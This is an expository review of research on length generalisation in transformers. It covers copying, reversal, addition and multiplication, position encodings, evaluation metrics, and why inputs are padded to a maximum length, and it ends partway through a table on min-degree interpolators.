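# Length generalisation of transformers on copying, reversal, addition and multiplication, and why inputs are padded to a maximum length

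## What length generalisation is and how it is tested

Length generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve instances of a task that are longer than any in its training data. For example, a model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits generalises in length if it can also add twenty-digit numbers. Most research concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Researchers use simple tasks with one correct answer because a short program can then generate examples of any length and check the model's answers.

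Copying, reversal, addition and multiplication are among the most common of these tasks. Given the string a c d b, a model must output a c d b to copy it and b d c a to reverse it. Given 653 + 49, it must output 702, and given 34 × 12, it must output 408. A person who can add on paper can also add longer numbers, because the procedure is the same and only takes more steps. The length of a copying or reversal instance is usually its number of symbols, and the length of an arithmetic instance is the number of digits in its operands. The greatest length in the training data is called the training length.

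A neural network that can handle longer inputs than it was trained on is useful for practical reasons. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that in collections of formal proofs and worked mathematics problems, the number of examples drops steeply with length. Training on long sequences also takes a lot of computation, because the computation for attention, a transformer's central operation, grows with the square of the length.

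### Tokens, attention and two kinds of transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A program splits the input into tokens, which in algorithmic tasks are usually single letters or digits. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and a stack of layers transforms these vectors.

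Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. From the vector at each position, a layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. To update one position, the layer compares its query with the key at every position to get a score for each, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values. If nearly all the weight falls on a single position, attention in effect retrieves the value at that position. A small network then processes each position separately. Training adjusts the parameters used in these steps to make the correct output more probable.

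None of the parameters in these steps depends on the number of tokens. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that this makes length generalisation possible, because one fixed setting of the parameters defines a function on sequences of every length. Their simplest example is counting from a to b. A correct rule for the next token is to find the two endpoints, look up the latest number written, stop if it equals b and otherwise write the next number. This rule works at any length, and a transformer they trained on counts of up to 50 numbers produced counts of up to 100 almost perfectly.

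The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder, but later researchers often use only one of them. In an encoder-only model, every position can attend to every other, and the model predicts all outputs at once, so it needs a position for each token of the answer. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2023) therefore appends as many empty tokens to the input as the answer has symbols and reads the answer from those positions. In a decoder-only model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the model writes its output one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. Unlike an encoder-only model, it can use what it has already written as working memory, but a wrong token also becomes part of the input for every later token.

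### How a transformer represents position

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, because a weighted average doesn't change when its terms are reordered. Designers therefore add a position encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence.

Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token's vector. In the learned version, these vectors are set separately during training. If no training example reaches position 41, its vector either does not exist or still holds its random starting values. Vaswani and colleagues instead computed the vectors from sine and cosine waves, which supply a value for any position, and hoped this would let the model extrapolate. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) tested these sine and cosine encodings on a language model trained on 512 tokens at a time. The model's predictions improved with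 up to 20 extra tokens, held steady up to about 50 and then got worse.

Relative encodings depend only on the distance between two tokens. The language model T5 adds a learned number to each attention score based on this distance, using the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. ALiBi, proposed by Press and colleagues, has no learned parameters. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from each score, so distant tokens count for less. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score between them depends on position only through the difference between their positions.

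*Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) introduces FIRE, which also adds a number to each attention score but uses a small network to compute it. In FIRE's basic form, the number for a token at position i attending to one at position j is f((i − j)/i), where f is the function the network learns. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer sequence gives f more closely spaced inputs rather than inputs outside that range.

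Ruoss and colleagues proposed randomised positions, which can be combined with any of these. At each training step they draw position numbers at random from a range much larger than the sequences need, 1 to 2,048 for sequences of at most 40 tokens, and sort them. The fifth token might thus receive position 311. The tokens stay in order, and over many steps the model is trained on large position numbers without ever being given a long sequence. Setting the range requires knowing roughly how long the test sequences will be. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) uses continuous values instead of whole numbers.

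A decoder-only model can also work without any positional encoding. Its first position can attend to one token, its second to two, and so on, so the network can infer each position from the number of tokens it can attend to. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single layer can recover absolute positions in this way. In an encoder-only model, every position can attend to the whole input, so without an encoding the model treats its input as an unordered collection.

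Training corrects a network only on the inputs it contains, so the network's response to an unseen position, such as place 41, or an unseen distance, such as 60, may be anything. Relative encodings reduce this problem but don't remove it, because longer sequences contain longer distances. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five options for position encoding on ten tasks, nearly all the models were close to perfect at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, the T5 encoding and no encoding did best, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary did about as badly as sine-wave absolute positions. This ranking is not universal. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found FIRE well ahead of no encoding on addition. Ruoss and colleagues note another obstacle, which is that attention becomes less sharply focused as the sequence grows.

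### The standard test

Experimenters usually train a model on instances with lengths from 1 to a fixed maximum L until it is near perfect on new instances of those lengths. They then score it separately at each greater length. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained up to length 20 and tested up to 40. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained below length 20 and tested from 20 to 60. The spread of training lengths can matter as much as the maximum. In the counting task of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

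Most of these studies report exact-match accuracy, the share of test instances on which every output token is right. Others report per-token accuracy, the share of individual tokens that are right. The two can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model gets each token right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets a whole answer right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 tokens and about 13% for 200. To reach 95% exact match on 100-token answers, it would need a per-token accuracy of about 99.95%. Real errors often cluster, which makes exact match somewhat higher than this calculation suggests, but still far below per-token accuracy.

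The score expected from random guessing also depends on the metric. Ruoss and colleagues list it as 50% for string reversal, which makes sense only as per-token accuracy, since the exact-match score on a string of 41 binary symbols would be practically zero. A more lenient variant for decoder-only models supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so that mistakes do not carry forward. The addition scores in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) were measured this way.

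A second difficulty is knowing which runs a published figure describes. Researchers usually train the same design several times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, and results on long instances vary greatly from seed to seed. If each run has a one in five chance of succeeding completely and otherwise fails, the best of ten runs will look perfect about 89% of the time, while the median run will usually be a failure. The best run is evidence that training can find a solution, and the median indicates what to expect from a typical attempt.

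In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) report medians for their addition models, note that Zhou, Alon and colleagues report maxima, and give their own maxima as well. The median accuracy of their six-layer models declines slightly at long lengths, while the maximum is near perfect up to 200 digits. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reports the mean of three models.

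| Study | Training lengths | Longest test | Score | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1–20 | 40 | exact match | three seeds per task |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 1–40 | 500 | per token, averaged over lengths 41–500 | best of 30 (ten seeds, three learning rates) |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 1–40 digits | 100 digits | exact match | best of ten |
| Cho and colleagues | 1–30 digits | 200 digits | exact match | median of eight |

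Results also depend on which saved version of a model is tested. Cho and colleagues never train their models on 200-digit additions, but they keep the version from each run with the lowest error on those additions. A version chosen using only short sums might do worse.

### Telling a procedure from a shortcut

A model with perfect accuracy at the trained lengths may have learned the intended procedure, or it may have learned a shortcut that gives the same answers only on the kind of input seen in training. Testing the model on longer inputs is an easy way to distinguish between these possibilities.

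Models that are equally accurate at the trained length can differ on longer inputs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers, without position encodings, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Every model reached perfect accuracy at that length. When the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to zero. Only the models that needed both layers could sort longer lists, and they did so almost without error. The models that used one layer also failed on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. Random lists of 16 rarely contain many numbers close in value, so tests at the trained length missed this fault. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more such numbers, which exposes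 it.

A model that fails at length 41 may have learned a shortcut, but it may also have learned a sound procedure and then failed because it was given a position vector that had not been trained. Success up to length 100 is evidence only about lengths up to 100. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues expect accuracy to decline eventually even in good cases, because training is noisy and computers store numbers with limited precision.

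### Early results on pretrained language models

Anil and colleagues ran the first broad study of length generalisation in large pretrained models, using Google's LaMDA family. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The other was to follow a short program that assigns true or false to variables and give the final value. They combined three techniques: fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task; prompting, which places a few solved examples in the input without changing the model's parameters; and a scratchpad, where the model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

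| Technique | Trained or prompted lengths | Longer instances | Better with larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | near perfect | poor | no |
| Prompting | poor | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | near perfect | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | near perfect | poor | no |
| Prompting and scratchpad | fair | fair | yes |
| All three | near perfect | near perfect on parity, not on programs | yes |

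Plain fine-tuning failed at every model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. To find out why, Anil and colleagues tested parity on 30-bit strings, varying only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect in that range and no better than guessing outside it. Unseen positions could not explain the failure, because all the strings were the same length. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to count the ones and match each count seen in training to an answer, which does not work for other counts.

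Adding a scratchpad to fine-tuning did not help enough, even though keeping a running parity reduces the task to one easy step per bit. The researchers then surrounded inputs and scratchpads with dummy tokens, so that the total length stayed constant and the relevant bit was always at the same distance. Accuracy improved, but the models still failed on longer strings. Generalisation became perfect only when the researchers hid every token that the current step did not need, so the main fault was attention to irrelevant tokens.

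Prompting with a scratchpad gave different results. The prompt presented parity as a story about people flipping or not flipping a coin and included a few short worked solutions. Without fine-tuning on the task, the largest model, with 128 billion parameters, could extend the pattern to 20 flips and got many answers right.

Later work has gone much further. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on parity, with a scratchpad and marker symbols that identify each bit, and most runs were perfect on 50 bits once the training length exceeded about 35. Cho and colleagues went from 30-digit to 200-digit addition with a median exact match above 95%. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a special transformer with only 280 learnable parameters that evaluates true-or-false expressions of any length without error after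 training on shallow ones. Standard transformers still have trouble with parity. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), they generalise on counting and majority tasks but not on parity without intermediate steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that written-out steps alone are not enough. Results improved when places in the input had their own marker tokens and the steps recorded changes of value, both in models trained from scratch and in prompts for pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters.

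## How inputs of different lengths are written, and why they are padded

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, so an experimenter who wants it to add 57 and 948 must choose how to write the sum. Operands can differ in length within a sum and between sums, and many researchers pad them with zeros or a special symbol. The table shows the sum in five common formats, with one token for each digit or sign.

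| Format | The sum as the model receives it in training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57+948=1005 | 11 |
| With pad tokens, masked out | 57+948=1005□□□ | 14 |
| Zero-padded to the longer operand | 057+948=1005 | 12 |
| Zero-padded to a maximum length of 5 | 00057+00948=001005 | 18 |
| Packed with other sums | 57+948=1005 ↵ 6+31=37 ↵ 820+4=8… | as many as the context holds |

In the second row, □ is a pad token, a symbol with no content. Three pad tokens make the sum as long as 3104+2290=5394, which the computer processes at the same time. The program masks the pad tokens by setting the attention weights on them to zero and ignoring the model's predictions at those places. The answer is then the same as it would be without them, as long as the real tokens keep their position numbers.

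Leading zeros leave a number's value unchanged, but the model processes them like any other digit. An experimenter can add zeros to the shorter operand until it is as long as the longer one. If the longer operand has M digits, the answer is padded to M + 1, because the sum of two M-digit numbers never has more digits than that. Cho and colleagues use this rule in *Position Coupling*, where 653+49=702 becomes 653+049=0702. The length still varies from problem to problem, unless the experimenter pads every operand to a maximum length N. Every answer then has N + 1 digits, and every problem takes up 3N + 3 tokens, including the plus and equals signs.

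Other operations need different widths. For multiplication, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) pads both factors to n digits and the product to 2n. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) adds many numbers at once and pads each to the greatest length the total could have. Eleven two-digit numbers can add up to as much as 99 × 11 = 1089, so each gets four digits.

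Letters have no equivalent of a leading zero, so an experimenter pads a four-letter copying or reversal input to six places with pad tokens, as in a c d b □ □. These tokens are usually left unmasked, which makes them part of the input. Pad tokens can also fill the unused places in numbers, but the model then needs an extra rule that □ + 9 is 9, whereas with zeros the ordinary rule for 0 + 9 is enough. The advantage of pad tokens over zeros is that they show where a number ends.

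Packing avoids filler by joining instances into one long text and cutting it into pieces that fill the model's context, the longest sequence it accepts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained small models on examples joined this way. If the cuts fall at varying points, the same sum can appear anywhere in the context, so training reaches all the position vectors. This alone does not produce length generalisation. Cho and colleagues imitated the effect by starting the position numbers of each sum at a random value, and their models still did poorly on longer additions.

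### Equal arrays and a fixed domain

The most practical reason for padding is speed. Graphics processors work on many instances at once, stored as rows of a rectangular array, so the instances must have equal length. Masked pad tokens are enough to achieve this, and each batch only needs padding to the length of its longest instance. Speed therefore doesn't explain why an experimenter would pad a whole dataset to one maximum length, or use filler that the model can see.

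A maximum length also makes the task simpler to define. Without padding, addition is a family of functions, one for each pair of operand lengths. Padding the operands to N digits replaces this family with a single function from pairs of N-digit strings to strings of N + 1 digits, where shorter numbers have zeros in the higher places. For N = 5 there are 10¹⁰ possible inputs, of which 10⁶, or 0.01%, are pairs of numbers with up to three digits. A theorist can then ask which functions agree on that 0.01% and how they differ on the rest, which is the subject of the next section. Some simpler networks, including many that theorists analyse, have a fixed number of inputs and can only accept the task in this form.

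After padding, the length of the input no longer indicates the size of the problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that length is an unreliable guide even without padding, since 1+1234= is shorter than 123+123= but involves a four-digit number. They therefore define the scale of a sum by the number of digit places in use, whatever the format. On this definition, a model trained on three-digit sums padded to five places still has to generalise in length to solve a four-digit sum, although both inputs have the same number of tokens.

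### Keeping matching digits in matching places

To add two numbers, a model has to combine digits with the same place value, such as units with units and tens with tens. In plain format, the tens digit is the first digit of 57 but the second digit of 948. A model with absolute position encoding has to learn every such arrangement separately. Padding the numbers to a maximum length gives each place value one fixed position in each operand and in the answer.

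Padding can also fix the distances between matching digits, which matters for relative position encodings. Suppose all three numbers are in reversed format, with the units digit first. (A later section explains why this order makes carrying easier.) For N = 5 the sum becomes 75000+84900=500100. Number the tokens from 1, and let j be 0 for units, 1 for tens and so on. Then:

- digit j of the first operand is at position 1 + j;
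- digit j of the second operand is at position N + 2 + j, after the plus sign;
- digit j of the answer is at position 2N + 3 + j, after the equals sign.

A decoder-only model predicts each token from the position just before it, so it predicts digit j of the answer from position 2N + 2 + j. The matching digit of the second operand is (2N + 2 + j) − (N + 2 + j) = N positions back, and the matching digit of the first operand is (2N + 2 + j) − (1 + j) = 2N + 1 positions back. Since j cancels out, these two distances apply to every digit of every sum.

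In the example, the model predicts the tens digit of the answer from position 13, where it has just written the units digit 5. The 4 of 948 is five positions back, and the 5 of 57 is eleven positions back. When the model predicts the hundreds digit from position 14, the 9 of 948 and a padding zero are at those same distances.

Without padding, the distances depend on the operands' lengths. If the first has m digits and the second has n, the matching digits are n and m + n + 1 positions back. These distances are 3 and 6 for 75+849=, and 2 and 6 if the operands are swapped. Once the shorter number has no digits left, its distance no longer leads to a matching digit. For example, when the model predicts the thousands digit of 75+849=, six positions back is the 8, which is the units digit of the second number. The model therefore has to work out how long each operand is and when to stop using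 its digits.

Padding to the longer operand solves only part of this problem. Within a sum, the distances are M and 2M + 1 for every digit, but they grow as the operands get longer. A 15-digit sum requires looking back 15 and 31 positions, which a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits has never had to do. Padding to a fixed maximum length makes the distances the same for short and long sums.

The calculation also depends on all three numbers being written in the same direction. Many studies reverse only the answer. With padding to N digits, the matching digits are then 2j + 1 and N + 2 + 2j positions back, so the distances increase by two with every digit the model writes. Position coupling avoids this by giving digits of the same place value the same position number.

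Chen and colleagues tested relative position encodings on sums without padding. They trained the language model GPT-2 on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to four digits, written in reversed format, and tested it on five-digit sums. It failed with an ordinary relative encoding. They then tried their own encoding, RPE-Square, which compares how far two tokens are from markers such as the plus and equals signs. This lets the model match the third digit after the start with the third digit after the plus sign, however long the numbers are. With RPE-Square, the model generalised to five digits and was nearly perfectly accurate after 200,000 training steps. This supports the view that shifting distances were the obstacle, although the test numbers were only one digit longer than the longest in training.

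### The length of the answer

The number of places for the answer can reveal part of the solution. An encoder-only model that receives one empty token per answer symbol gets four for 57 + 948 = 1005 and three for 57 + 842 = 899. This count alone shows whether the sum reaches 1000, which the model would otherwise have to compute by carrying. If every answer has N + 1 places, the count does not reveal this.

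A decoder-only model has no output positions set out in advance and has to end its answer at the right point. Models often fail at this on longer sums. Lee and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to three digits using a detailed scratchpad, so no answer in its training data had more than four digits. They then tested it on 8465 + 3541, which is 12006. The model dropped a digit from each operand and answered 1197. The researchers then supplied more and more of the working, but even when every intermediate step was filled in correctly and the model only had to copy out the result, it wrote 1206.

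Shen and colleagues saw the same kind of error in a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits. Given longer numbers, it left out some of the digits and stopped after ten steps. Padding to a maximum length prevents this form of error, because every answer has the same number of digits in training and in testing. The model doesn't have to decide when to stop, so a good score on padded sums doesn't show that it could.

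### Extra positions to compute in

Every token gives a network one more position at which to store and process information, so filler might help by providing more room. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced an early example, the Neural GPU, before the transformer existed. The Neural GPU places a sequence of n symbols in a grid n cells long and four cells wide, with 24 numbers in each cell. At every step it updates each cell from its neighbours. It takes n steps, so longer inputs get more computing steps as well as more space.

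The Neural GPU produces one output symbol for each input symbol, so Kaiser and Sutskever needed a pad symbol. Two 4-bit binary numbers and the sign between them take up nine places, but their sum needs only five, so pad symbols fill the other four. In the duplication task the output is twice as long as the input, so the padding goes in the input instead. The two operands always had the same number of bits, with zeros filling any unused places. The best models trained on numbers of up to 20 bits and then added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error. The researchers trained 729 models for each result, and usually only a few generalised that far.

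Recent theory describes more exactly what extra tokens can do for transformers, using classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most as a power of the input length, where some gates take a majority vote of their inputs. AC⁰ is a smaller class, without majority gates. Addition is in AC⁰, while multiplication is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

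*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if enough blank tokens are appended to the input. The proof describes each problem by a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. For an input of length n, a formula with k variables has nᵏ possible assignments, and the transformer uses one blank token for each. Each layer evaluates the next larger part of the formula for all assignments at once. The paper also shows that with ℓ × n blank tokens, a decoder-only model can reproduce the outputs of an encoder-only model with ℓ layers. The blank tokens form ℓ blocks, and each block can attend to all of the previous one.

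London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied transformers that store numbers with fixed, limited precision. These transformers can compute only part of AC⁰ without filler tokens, but can compute all of it with enough of them, because they can use one filler token for each gate of a circuit and one for each wire. In an experiment, two-layer decoder-only transformers learned parity with filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

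Adding padding tokens does not replace adding layers. Padding gives a transformer more workspace, whereas repeating layers adds steps that can build on one another (*Looped Transformers*, 2026). A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if the padding grows polynomially with the input length. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), these results hold for several kinds of attention and different model widths, and depend mainly on depth and numerical precision.

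These theorems do not explain why padding numbers to a maximum length would help on long instances. They concern what a transformer can compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting. They also need the number of blank tokens to grow with the input, whereas padding to a maximum length adds fewer blanks as the input gets longer. With N = 5, a one-digit operand has four spare places and a five-digit operand has none.

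### Experiments with and without padding

Lee and colleagues compared formats for three-digit addition. They trained NanoGPT, a decoder-only transformer with 10.6 million parameters and absolute positions, on 10,000 sums with operands of one to three digits, then tested it on new sums. Zero-padding, which turns 112+29=141 into 112+029=0141, raised accuracy from 88.17% with plain sums to 97.74%.

A much smaller change, putting a dollar sign at the start and end of each plain sum, helped just as much as zero-padding and gave 97.76% accuracy. The researchers therefore used dollar signs instead of zero-padding for the reversed format. Dollar signs do not line up the digits, so better alignment may not be the reason zero-padding helped. The two changes may both make it easier to locate each sum in a packed text, because dollar signs mark the boundaries and zero-padding puts them at regular intervals.

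Neither figure measures length generalisation, because the test sums were no longer than the training sums. In separate tests without zero-padding, Lee and colleagues found no length generalisation. A model trained on sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. Another, trained on one-digit and three-digit operands with reversed answers and dollar signs, failed on both two-digit and four-digit operands. The two-digit failure shows how closely the models' methods were tied to particular lengths. Zero-padding might have prevented it, since 57 would have become 057, with both digits in places that three-digit operands had already used.

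Padding had a much larger effect in multiplication. Shen and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. The model had to write the product without intermediate steps. They tested padding and reversing the product's digits, separately and together.

| Format | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
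| Plain | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Padded | 86% | 73% | 59% |
| Reversed product | 100% | 28% | 2% |
| Padded, with reversed product | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, padding alone raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 1% to 59%. The benefit must come mainly from padding the shorter training examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that padding puts easy and hard products in the same format, so that a single rule covers both and what the model learns from the easy ones carries over to the hard ones. Extra room to compute cannot explain the gain, because five-digit factors already fill all their places and their product has nine or ten digits, so padding adds at most one zero to the whole instance. Memorisation cannot explain it either, because the training set contained only about 12,000 of the 8.1 billion possible products of two five-digit numbers.

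With both changes and a maximum of 15 digits, accuracy was at least 99% for all factors of up to 12 digits and 84% for two 15-digit factors. With a maximum of 20 digits, results for large numbers were poor, although the researchers did not tune the training for that case. These tests show that padding can make a hard function learnable from few examples, but they did not test whether the model could multiply numbers longer than those in training.

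In another experiment, Shen and colleagues linked easy and hard cases without padding. They kept the reversed product and replaced the second factor with a single digit in a third of the training examples. Accuracy on 4 × 4-digit multiplication rose from 28% to 84%, but on 5 × 5-digit multiplication it reached only 17%.

For longer additions, the same researchers made the positions irregular instead of using padding to keep them regular. They trained models on sums of 2 to 10 digits, with the working written out digit by digit. In one version, they inserted spaces at random between the characters, so a digit's position no longer indicated its place value.

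| Format | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular spacing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Fuller working, which repeats the remaining digits at each step | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

Random spaces let the model handle one more digit. The fuller working added two or three, but only when the researchers started from a pretrained model. These gains are small, but they show that the regular positions that help a model at the trained lengths can stop it from handling longer inputs. Shen and colleagues also conclude that position information helps with complicated calculations, but that relying on it too much hurts generalisation to additional digits.

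The same reliance also lowers accuracy when a sum appears in a different setting. Shen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of bare sums and short dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues contained few sums of four or five digits, so the model had to learn these mostly from the bare sums. With absolute positions and regular spacing, accuracy on five-digit sums in dialogues was 12%. It rose to 82% when the bare sums contained random spaces, and to 99% with regular spacing but no position encoding.

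Two studies of position coupling tested padding on instances longer than the training length. In one, Cho and colleagues trained models to add 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, writing each running total in a scratchpad, and tested them on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. With zero-padding, the standard six-layer models had a median exact match of at least 67.8% at every combination of length and number of operands. Without it, accuracy fell moderately, but the models still generalised well to additional operands, and accuracy remained reasonable for numbers of fewer than 25 digits. The researchers conclude that zero-padding helps but is not strictly necessary. The position numbers in these models already indicate which digits belong together, so removing the zeros loses less information than it would in a model with ordinary positions.

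The effect also depends on the size of the model. In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues compared formats for adding two numbers, using one-layer and six-layer models. The one-layer models generalised almost perfectly when the numbers were zero-padded and either the answer or every number was reversed. Zero-padding helped them somewhat even without reversal. The six-layer models did better than the one-layer models when either padding or reversal was missing, but slightly worse when both were present. The researchers suggest that padding and reversal make the task simple enough for a small model to learn the right procedure, while a large model has enough capacity to learn a shortcut instead.

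### What padding costs

A model trained on numbers padded to N = 5 digits can't be given a six-digit number. Raising N to 6 after training doesn't solve this, because it changes the positions of digits in every sum. In reversed format, the second operand then starts at position 8 instead of 7, and the matching digits are 6 and 13 positions back instead of 5 and 11. Testing 100-digit sums therefore requires choosing N = 100 before training. Position coupling has a similar limit, since the highest position number is fixed in advance, but raising that limit doesn't change the distances within a short sum.

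A large maximum also wastes computation. With N = 100, every sum takes 303 tokens, even 1+1=2, which needs five in plain format. If every token attends to every other, that means about 92,000 comparisons per layer instead of 25. Padding therefore loses part of the computational saving that makes training on short instances attractive.

A more serious problem is that the unused places contain only zeros during training. Suppose a model trains on sums of up to three digits, padded to five. Padding lets training update the position vectors for the fourth and fifth digits, but those digits are always zero, and so are the last two digits of the reversed answer. A model that ignores the fourth and fifth digits and always ends its answer with two zeros makes no mistakes in training, but it would fail on a test sum with a 7 in the thousands place.

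A model can also come to depend on the padding. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained a Neural GPU that multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It could answer 2 × 2 but could fail when the same factors were written with many leading zeros. Random 100-digit numbers almost never begin with many zeros, so this fault barely affected the average score. A later section describes an encoder-only addition model that came to rely on the gap left by pad tokens.

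Finally, padding can make per-token accuracy misleading. When two three-digit numbers are padded to N = 20 and added, the answer has 21 digits, and at least 17 of them are leading zeros because the sum is at most 1998. A model that writes only zeros gets at least 17 of the 21 tokens (about 81%) right, while its exact-match accuracy is practically zero.

The distortion changes with length, which matters even more for tests of length generalisation. Suppose a model copies strings padded to 20 places and always predicts the filler correctly, but predicts each real symbol correctly only 60% of the time. Its per-token accuracy is 90% on strings of length 5 and 60% on strings of length 20. It appears to get worse as strings grow longer, although it copies each symbol equally well at every length. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving filler out of the score or by reporting exact match, as Kaiser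 and Sutskever did.

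## What short padded examples leave undetermined

When inputs are padded to a maximum length, a longer instance is the same size as a training input but has digits in places that held only padding during training. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes addition this way, using an example in which each number has 20 places and the training numbers use at most five of them. Even a training set containing all 10¹⁰ pairs of numbers with up to five digits would cover only one in 10³⁰ of the 10⁴⁰ pairs with up to 20 digits.

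More short sums would not help, because they contain no information about the unused places. Suppose a smaller task has three input bits and a yes-or-no answer, and the third bit never changes in training. Training then covers four of the eight possible inputs. The answers to the other four could be anything, so 2⁴ = 16 different functions fit the training data perfectly.

### Generalisation on the unseen

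In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this situation in general. They remove part of a task's domain from training, train a model on all the rest until it makes no errors there, and then measure its error on the removed part, a test they call generalisation on the unseen. Failure on this test cannot be due to too few examples of the seen part or to a model too small to fit them. That leaves the question of which of the many functions that fit the seen part training tends to find.

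The main example is parity. When bits are written as +1 or −1, the parity of a string is the product of its bits, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so +1 can serve as padding for parity just as a leading zero does for addition.

Suppose the inputs have three places but the training strings use only two, so x₃ is always +1. The correct function is x₁x₂x₃, but the simpler function x₁x₂ gives the same answer on every training input. When x₃ is −1, x₁x₂x₃ equals −x₁x₂, so the simpler function is wrong on every longer string. The mixture (1 − a)x₁x₂ + a·x₁x₂x₃ also matches the training data for any number a.

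### The min-degree interpolator

Abbe and colleagues find that several kinds of network tend towards the simpler function, in a precise sense. Every function of ±1 bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different variables. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The degree of a product is the number of variables in it, so this sum has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3.

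An interpolator is a function that matches all the training data. Each interpolator has a total for each degree, which is the sum of the squared weights of that degree in its expression. Of two interpolators, the one with the smaller total at the highest degree where their totals differ ranks lower. For the majority vote, the totals from degree 3 down to degree 0 are ¼, 0, ¾ and 0. The min-degree interpolator is the interpolator that ranks lowest. There is always exactly one, because the average of two different interpolators with equal totals would also fit the data and rank lower than both.

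In the parity example, the min-degree interpolator is x₁x₂. More generally, replacing a variable that stays constant in training with its constant value lowers the degree without changing the function's values on the training data. The min-degree interpolator therefore does not depend on any position that held only padding in training.

Suppose a network is trained to copy strings of +1 and −1, with +1 as the padding and no training string longer than three symbols. The correct output at the fourth place is x₄, but x₄ is always +1 in training, so the constant +1 fits equally well and has degree 0 rather than 1. A network that prefers the lowest-degree fit would copy the first three symbols and fill the rest of its answer with padding. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the min-degree interpolator fails on longer inputs whenever the correct function depends on a place beyond the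 training length, as it does in copying, reversal, addition and multiplication.

A shortcut can also exist when every variable changes in training. Suppose the task is the parity of two bits, and training includes every input except the one where both are −1. In each training input at least one bit is +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying this out and rearranging gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The degree-2 product therefore equals a degree-1 polynomial on every training input, but not on the missing one.

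| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Parity, x₁x₂ | Min-degree interpolator, x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
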